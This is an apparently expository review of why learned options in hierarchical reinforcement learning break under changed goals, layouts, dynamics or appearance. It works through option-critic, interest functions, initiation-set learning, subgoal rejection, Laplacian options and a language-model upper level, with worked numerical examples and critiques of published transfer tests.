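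## How learned options fail in new environments

A skill learned in one task saves effort in a later one only if it still works there. Most experiments with hierarchical agents train and test them in the same environment, so a skill can succeed for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. For example, an agent may learn an option that takes it to a doorway by going to row 3, column 6, without learning anything about doorways.

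### Four kinds of change

If each part of a hierarchy did only its own job, a change in the environment would damage some parts and leave the others intact:

| Change | Example | Should survive | Needs relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved goal | The reward moves to another room | The options' policies and stopping points | The upper level's choices and the options' values |
| New layout | A doorway moves along its wall | Movements that depend only on what is nearby, such as stepping through a gap | Where each option can start, where it leads and what it is worth |
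| New dynamics | The floor becomes slippery | The order of subgoals, if the agent can still reach them | The options' policies, durations and values |
| New appearance | The walls change colour | Everything that depends only on the latent state | The encoder |

Option-critic trains every option on the task reward, so an option may learn part of the route to a particular goal. If the goal then moves, both the option and the policy that chooses between options can fail. FuN's Worker has a milder form of this weakness because it receives the task reward as well as a reward for following the Manager's goals. In both designs the two levels share an encoder, so a change in appearance, such as a new wall colour, can disrupt both levels at once.

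Learned skills can fail when an environment's dynamics change. Klissarov and colleagues imagine an agent with a trained skill for opening doors that meets a sticking door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. The rigid skill may fail where a policy that chooses primitive actions could find the right movement. An agent that keeps its primitive actions can work around the failed skill, but it has to learn the new movement from scratch. FuN's transfer to a different action repeat involved a mild change in dynamics.

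### A doorway that has moved

Suppose an option-critic agent observes only its position in the grid and has learned an option that leads to the east doorway of a room. The doorway then moves three cells down the same wall.

The option's policy still leads the agent to the cell beside the old doorway and then moves it right, into the wall. The agent stays in that cell, and the policy selects right again. Like the necrotic options in Liu and Jing's grid, the policy has converged on one action and is slow to learn another.

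The termination function prolongs the mistake. It learned to stop the option at the old doorway, which the agent can no longer enter, and to let the option continue inside the room. If the stopping probability inside the room is, say, 0.01, the agent pushes against the wall for 100 steps on average before the upper level can choose again. Even if a few random slips carried the agent down to the new doorway, the option might not stop there, because that cell used to be a wall and the termination function was never trained on it.

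When the option does stop, the upper level will probably pick it again, because its estimated value is out of date. Suppose the old doorway was worth 0.9 and γ is 0.99. From the cell beside it, the critic's estimate for the east option is then 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Another option, which leads out through the south doorway, is really worth 0.80 from the same cell. Each bump into the wall earns no reward and leaves the agent in place, so as long as the east option still looks best, the critic's target is 0.99 times its current estimate. At a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls by only 0.5% per bump and takes 22 bumps to drop below 0.80. At a learning rate of 0.1, it takes 108 bumps.

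Even then the agent stays stuck, because the option is still running. The termination gradient now raises the stopping probability, but very slowly. A stopping probability of 0.01 corresponds to a parameter value of about −4.6, and with an advantage of −0.1 and a learning rate of 0.25, one update raises that value by about 0.00025. Interrupting the option as soon as another one has a higher estimated value would help, but not before the 22nd bump, because interruption relies on the same value estimates.

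The error also remains in the value estimates elsewhere in the room. Four steps from the old doorway, the east option still has an estimated value of 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 0.865. If the south option's estimated value there is 0.83, the agent chooses the east option and heads for the wall again. With one-step updates, the correction spreads back by roughly one cell per walk. A neural network might spread it faster, but it might also lower the estimated values of options that still work.

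### Features centred on the agent

The option's policy would still have worked with a different description of the state. *Building Portable Options* (Konidaris and Barto, 2007) distinguishes the problem-space, in which the agent solves a particular task, from the agent-space, which consists of features that are present in every task and keep their meaning. The problem-space might use the coordinates of this grid, while the agent-space might use features such as the distance from the agent to the nearest wall on each side. The paper proposes learning options in agent-space so that the agent can reuse them in later tasks whose problem-spaces differ.

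In the example, an agent-centred option could follow the east wall until it finds a gap, step into the gap, and stop when there are walls close by on two opposite sides. This works without new training wherever the doorway is along the wall. If the doorway moves, the option still terminates inside it, because the termination function depends on the walls near the agent.

These features alone aren't enough for the upper level, because doorways look alike from inside and the same option may lead towards the goal in one room and into a dead end in the next. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris have the agent learn symbols from its own point of view, along with descriptions of what its skills do in terms of those symbols, and carry both from task to task. In each new task, the agent learns only how to connect them to that environment. The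 paper proves that the combination is sufficient for planning, and in two domains using it reduced the experience the agent needed in a new task.

Agent-centred features help with some of the changes in the table, such as a new layout, but not with others, such as a slippery floor. They also have to mean the same thing in the new environment. The distance to a wall means the same thing in any grid, but features extracted from a camera image do so only if the encoder still recognises a wall after its colour changes.

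### Where an option can start

An option with a sound policy may still fail if it starts in the wrong state. In option-critic, only a low estimated value keeps the policy over options from choosing an option where it is useless.

*Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) replaced the initiation set with a learned interest function, which gives each option a non-negative number in each state. The agent multiplies the upper level's probability for each option by that option's interest, then rescales the products to sum to one. If the upper level gives two options 50% each and their interests are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks them 90% and 10% of the time. An initiation set is the special case in which every interest is 0 or 1.

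Because the interest changes smoothly with its parameters, the task reward can train it. In each state s′ that the agent enters, the parameters move along

β(s′) × ∂Π(o′ | s′)/∂z × Q(s′, o′)

where β is the probability that the running option stops, Π the rescaled probability of picking option o′ next, and z the parameters of the interest functions. The update raises the interest in valuable options, most strongly in the places where other options tend to stop, so it links the end of one skill to the start of the next.

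In the four-rooms grid, the four options specialised in different regions, and across 70 runs the agent with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than plain option-critic. But the experimenters had fixed the upper level to pick options uniformly at random, so only the agent with interest functions had a way to choose between options. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much interest functions would help an agent that can learn its upper level.

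Khetarpal and colleagues let the upper level learn in their tests of reuse, which all changed the task partway through training:

- **A missing goal.** In a T-shaped maze with a goal in each arm, they removed the goal that the agent had visited more often. The agent with interest functions lost the least and returned to its original performance. The flat agent, PPO, didn't recover in the remaining training.
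- **A new colour.** In a 3D room, the agent first had to walk to a red box and then, after 150 episodes, to a blue one. The agent with interest functions adapted faster than both option-critic and PPO.
- **The opposite direction.** A simulated two-legged robot first earned reward for running forwards, then for running backwards. PPO did best before the change, and the agent with interest functions did best after it.

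All three agents kept learning after the change, so these results show how fast they recovered, but not whether an option worked at the first attempt in the new task. In the moved-doorway example, interest functions wouldn't prevent the initial failure. The interest in the east option would still be high, and because the interest update uses Q, the outdated value would help keep it high.

### Learning where an option succeeds

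An interest function reflects how much an option contributes to the task, whereas an initiation function in skill chaining reflects only whether the option reaches its own subgoal. *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2023) showed why the obvious way to learn an initiation function, training a classifier on recorded successes and failures, is unreliable while the option's policy is still being learned. Early failures stay in the training data after the policy has improved, and when an attempt fails at the last moment, every state along the way is labeled a failure, even those from which a slightly different ending would have succeeded.

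They instead trained the function by temporal differences, with the same step-by-step updates as in skill chaining. They also used the learned function, V, to reweight the classifier's examples. A success recorded in a state has weight V, and a failure has weight 1 − V.

The same weighting could help after a change in the environment. Suppose that before the doorway moved, the east option started from some cell 90 times and always succeeded. With an ordinary classifier, the estimated chance of success falls to 50% only after 90 failures. With the weighting, ten failures are enough if V has already dropped to 0.1, because the old successes count for 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the failures count for 10 × 0.9 = 9.

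However, V may not drop after the doorway moves, because the agent learns V from stored experience. Reusing that experience is safe when only the option's policy has changed, since the environment still responds to each action as it did before. Once the doorway has moved, the stored steps through the old doorway no longer match how the environment responds. New experience doesn't necessarily correct V either. When the agent bumps into the wall, it stays in the same state, so the target for V is V itself, and the estimate doesn't change unless the agent also counts running out of time as a failure.

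Two refinements that suit a stable environment would also work less well here. One variant of the classifier permanently gives every recorded success full weight, on the assumption that policies usually improve, so the 90 old successes would never lose their influence. Another refinement adds a bonus equal to the recent change in V, so that the agent keeps starting the option where its ability is changing. The bonus ignores the direction of the change, so if V falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the bonus is 0.5 and the total is still 0.9. The agent then keeps starting the option there, which is useful practice if the option can learn a way round but wastes time otherwise.

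Bagaria and colleagues didn't test any of this, because their experiments kept the environment fixed. In four rooms and the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, the ordinary classifier became less accurate during training because its predictions didn't keep up as the options improved. The new methods were more accurate and produced options that worked from more places. On two harder tasks for a robot hand, moving a lever and a slide, only the reweighted classifier consistently led to success rates above 50%. A skill-chaining agent also solved an ant maze with the new methods but failed with ordinary classifiers.

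### Targets that cannot be reached

An agent whose upper level sets subgoals may fail in a new environment because a subgoal is impossible to achieve. To be useful there, the network that proposes subgoals has to generalise beyond the states it has seen, and some of its proposals will be impossible. Zhao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most agents of this type pursue such subgoals without checking whether they can be achieved.

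Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, distinguish between targets that don't exist and targets that exist but are out of reach. To study both, they built a small game in which the agent crosses a 12 by 12 grid with patches of deadly lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then has to defeat a monster. A picture of the grid with no agent in it shows a state that can't exist. A state where the agent has the shield but not the sword exists, but an agent that has already picked up the sword can't reach it, because it can't put the sword down.

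The network that proposed targets produced impossible states about 3% of the time and unreachable ones about 5% of the time. A planner typically compares many targets, and if 8% of all proposals are bad, a set of 20 independent proposals will include at least one bad target about 81% of the time. A bad target does no harm if the planner ignores it, but a planner that wrongly treats a state beside the monster with both items in hand as reachable will rate that target above all the valid ones. Errors also accumulate across subgoals. At the same 8% rate, about 34% of plans with five independent subgoals would contain a bad one.

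#### An evaluator that rejects them

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is a separate network, the evaluator, which estimates how many steps the agent's current policy needs to reach a target. Write D(s, g) for the number of steps from state s to target g. After each step from s to s′, the estimate for s moves towards

1 + D(s′, g)

where D is zero if s′ meets the target, and infinite if the episode ends in s′ without meeting it. For a reachable target, the estimates settle at the true distance. For an impossible one, nothing ever anchors them at zero, so each update pushes them further up.

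The evaluator outputs the probability of reaching the target in each number of steps up to 15, and one more probability that the agent takes longer or never reaches it. Adding up the first n probabilities gives the probability of reaching the target within n steps. If nearly all the probability lies in the last category, the agent rejects the target and either gets another or explores at random. Because that category covers both cases, this version can't distinguish a very distant target from an unreachable one.

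The training data is the harder part, because agents that use hindsight goals, as HAC does, learn only about states they reached. An evaluator trained this way would have no examples of impossible targets. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the network that proposes targets. The other episodes supply states that can occur in the task but can no longer be reached in the current episode. For instance, an episode in which the agent took the shield first provides the "shield but no sword" state for an episode in which it took the sword first.

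#### Tests on unseen grids

The evaluator was added to two existing agents, Skipper and LEAP. Skipper, from Zhao's earlier work, connects candidate states into a small graph and plans a route through it. LEAP searches for a whole sequence of subgoals at once. Each agent trained on 50 grids for 1.5 million steps, with lava density set to 0.4. It was then tested on 80 new grids, 20 each at density settings of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. In training it could start almost anywhere, but in the tests it always started at the edge furthest from the monster, with neither item.

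Over 20 runs, both agents made fewer plans with impossible targets and succeeded more often on the new grids when they had the evaluator. The published results are curves, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state. Both improvements also appeared in a second set of grids without items, where the main danger was targeting states that don't exist. This is good evidence that bad targets cause failures in new layouts, because the experimenters could compute the truth about every target and compare it with the agent's estimate.

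The evaluator must be able to test whether the agent has reached a target. It could do this for HIRO's positions and Director's full states, at least with some tolerance, but not for FuN's goals, which are directions in the latent space and have no end point. Zhao and colleagues leave agents with directional goals to future work.

### Laplacian options when hallways close

An agent that keeps learning may do well in a changed environment even if its options aren't quite right, because they can still take it to useful places. In *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, Klissarov and Machado tested this in a nine-room grid, shown to the agent as an image. Partway through training, they moved the starting point and the goal. The agent couldn't see the goal, received no signal that anything had changed, and kept all its networks. In a harder version, they also closed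 most of the hallways between rooms.

With 30 runs per method, the agent with Laplacian options adapted much more quickly than the others in both versions, and its lead was larger after the change than before. These results are again plotted as curves, without a table. Several of the other agents explored using a bonus for unfamiliar states, which shrinks with each visit, whereas an option can still take the agent across the grid however often it has been used. With a bonus of 1/√N for a state visited N times, the bonus for a room falls to 1% of its initial value by the 10,000th visit. If the goal then moves into that room, the agent receives hardly any bonus for looking there.

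The closed hallways are a more demanding test because the Laplacian describes which states connect to which. Closing a hallway changes the eigenvectors and therefore the rewards that define the options. The agent kept retraining both the eigenvectors and the options, so its success doesn't show that the old options still worked. Klissarov and Machado think that some did, which is plausible because movements within a room stay valid. The published comparison doesn't include an agent whose options were frozen when the hallways closed, which would have separated reuse from fast relearning. Klissarov and Machado also tuned how often the agent used options for each version of the task, which is impossible when a change is unexpected.

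### A language model as the upper level

The *HERAKLES* agent (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) uses short phrases such as "collect wood" as goals instead of learned goal vectors. Its upper level, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads a description of the surroundings and picks a phrase. The lower level, a network with 2 million parameters, tries to carry it out.

At first the upper level can rely only on primitive actions. When it reaches a goal through a sequence of choices, the lower level trains on the whole sequence, labeled with that goal, and can eventually carry it out as one skill. Another network estimates how likely the lower level is to succeed at each goal from the current situation, much like an initiation function. A goal with an estimate of 80% appears among the upper level's choices 80% of the time. Every goal has a small minimum chance of appearing, so an early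 failure doesn't exclude it permanently.

Carta and colleagues trained the agent for 250,000 steps on 17 goals in a version of Crafter without enemies or hunger, and tested it on maps that it hadn't seen. The three other agents were FuN, with a description of the goal added to its Manager's input; POAD, the same language model choosing primitive actions without a lower level; and BOSS, in which a language model with fixed weights combines skills learned from demonstrations. These are the success rates over five runs:

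| Goal | HERAKLES | FuN | BOSS | POAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect wood (trained) | 92% | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| Collect 4 wood (new) | 91% | 8% | 55% | 7% |
| Make a wood pickaxe (trained) | 47% | 11% | 37% | 75% |
| Make a wood sword (new) | 40% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

If success on each piece of wood were independent, HERAKLES would collect four pieces 0.92⁴ = 72% of the time and FuN 28%. HERAKLES did much better, so its failures probably come from a few difficult situations rather than random failures on each piece. FuN did much worse, which suggests that its Manager hadn't learned to keep collecting wood after the first piece.

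The sword requires the same materials as the pickaxe, and only the last action differs. POAD made the pickaxe more often than any other agent but never made the sword, so it had apparently learned a routine for one phrase. This comparison supports the use of a hierarchy, because POAD has the same language model as HERAKLES. The evidence is weak, however. HERAKLES's success rate for the sword had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across runs. Carta and colleagues also write that the other agents failed to reuse skills for the sword, but BOSS's success rate was only four points lower for the sword than for the pickaxe. With reworded goals such as "gather wood", BOSS's overall score fell least, by 10%, against 16% for HERAKLES and about 26% for FuN.

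FuN's poor results are weak evidence about feudal hierarchies in general. In its original Atari experiments, FuN trained for hundreds of millions of steps, about a thousand times as long as in this comparison. It also had to learn from scratch what "4 wood" means, whereas the language model had learned about numbers and tools from text. On the 17 original goals, FuN's overall score was 7.8 out of 100, compared with 39.1 for HERAKLES, so FuN had little skill to transfer.

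### How often the environment is really new

These four groups ran seven kinds of transfer test. Three changed only where the agent started or what earned reward: the moved goal in nine rooms, the missing goal in the T-shaped maze and the reversed running direction. One changed the colour of a box, and one closed hallways in a grid the agent already knew. Only the lava grids and the Crafter maps were environments the agent had never seen, and they were the only tests in which it had to perform without further training. None of the seven changed the effects of the agent's actions. Seven tests are too few to represent the field, but the best-known early result, option-critic's recovery in four rooms, also came from a test that only moved the goal.

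Moving only the goal can't reveal whether an option depends on absolute position, because every position keeps its meaning. An agent that has memorised the route to each doorway would do as well as one that recognises doorways. This test does measure how quickly the upper level can recombine its options. Tests with continued training have a similar limit. A robot that recovers after 50 episodes has done well by the standards of these experiments, but anyone who relies on it also needs to know what it does in the first episode.

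The results on unseen maps support a stronger but still limited claim. The Crafter maps came from the same generator as the training maps, with the same objects and rules, and the upper level received the objects' names as text, so a change in their appearance couldn't affect it. The lava grids went further by varying the density of the lava beyond the training setting. The number of test maps also limits the claim. If an agent succeeded on every one of 40 randomly drawn maps, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. With 80 maps, the limit is about 4%. Both limits apply only to maps from the same generator.

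Success on the whole task also doesn't show which parts of the hierarchy still work in a new environment. The upper level can make up for a broken option by choosing others, and a good option can look useless if the upper level chooses it at the wrong times. Measuring each option's own success rate would distinguish these cases, provided that the experimenter froze the agent's weights and changed only one thing at a time. Wayfarer's demonstrations in unseen rooms did not include this measurement.
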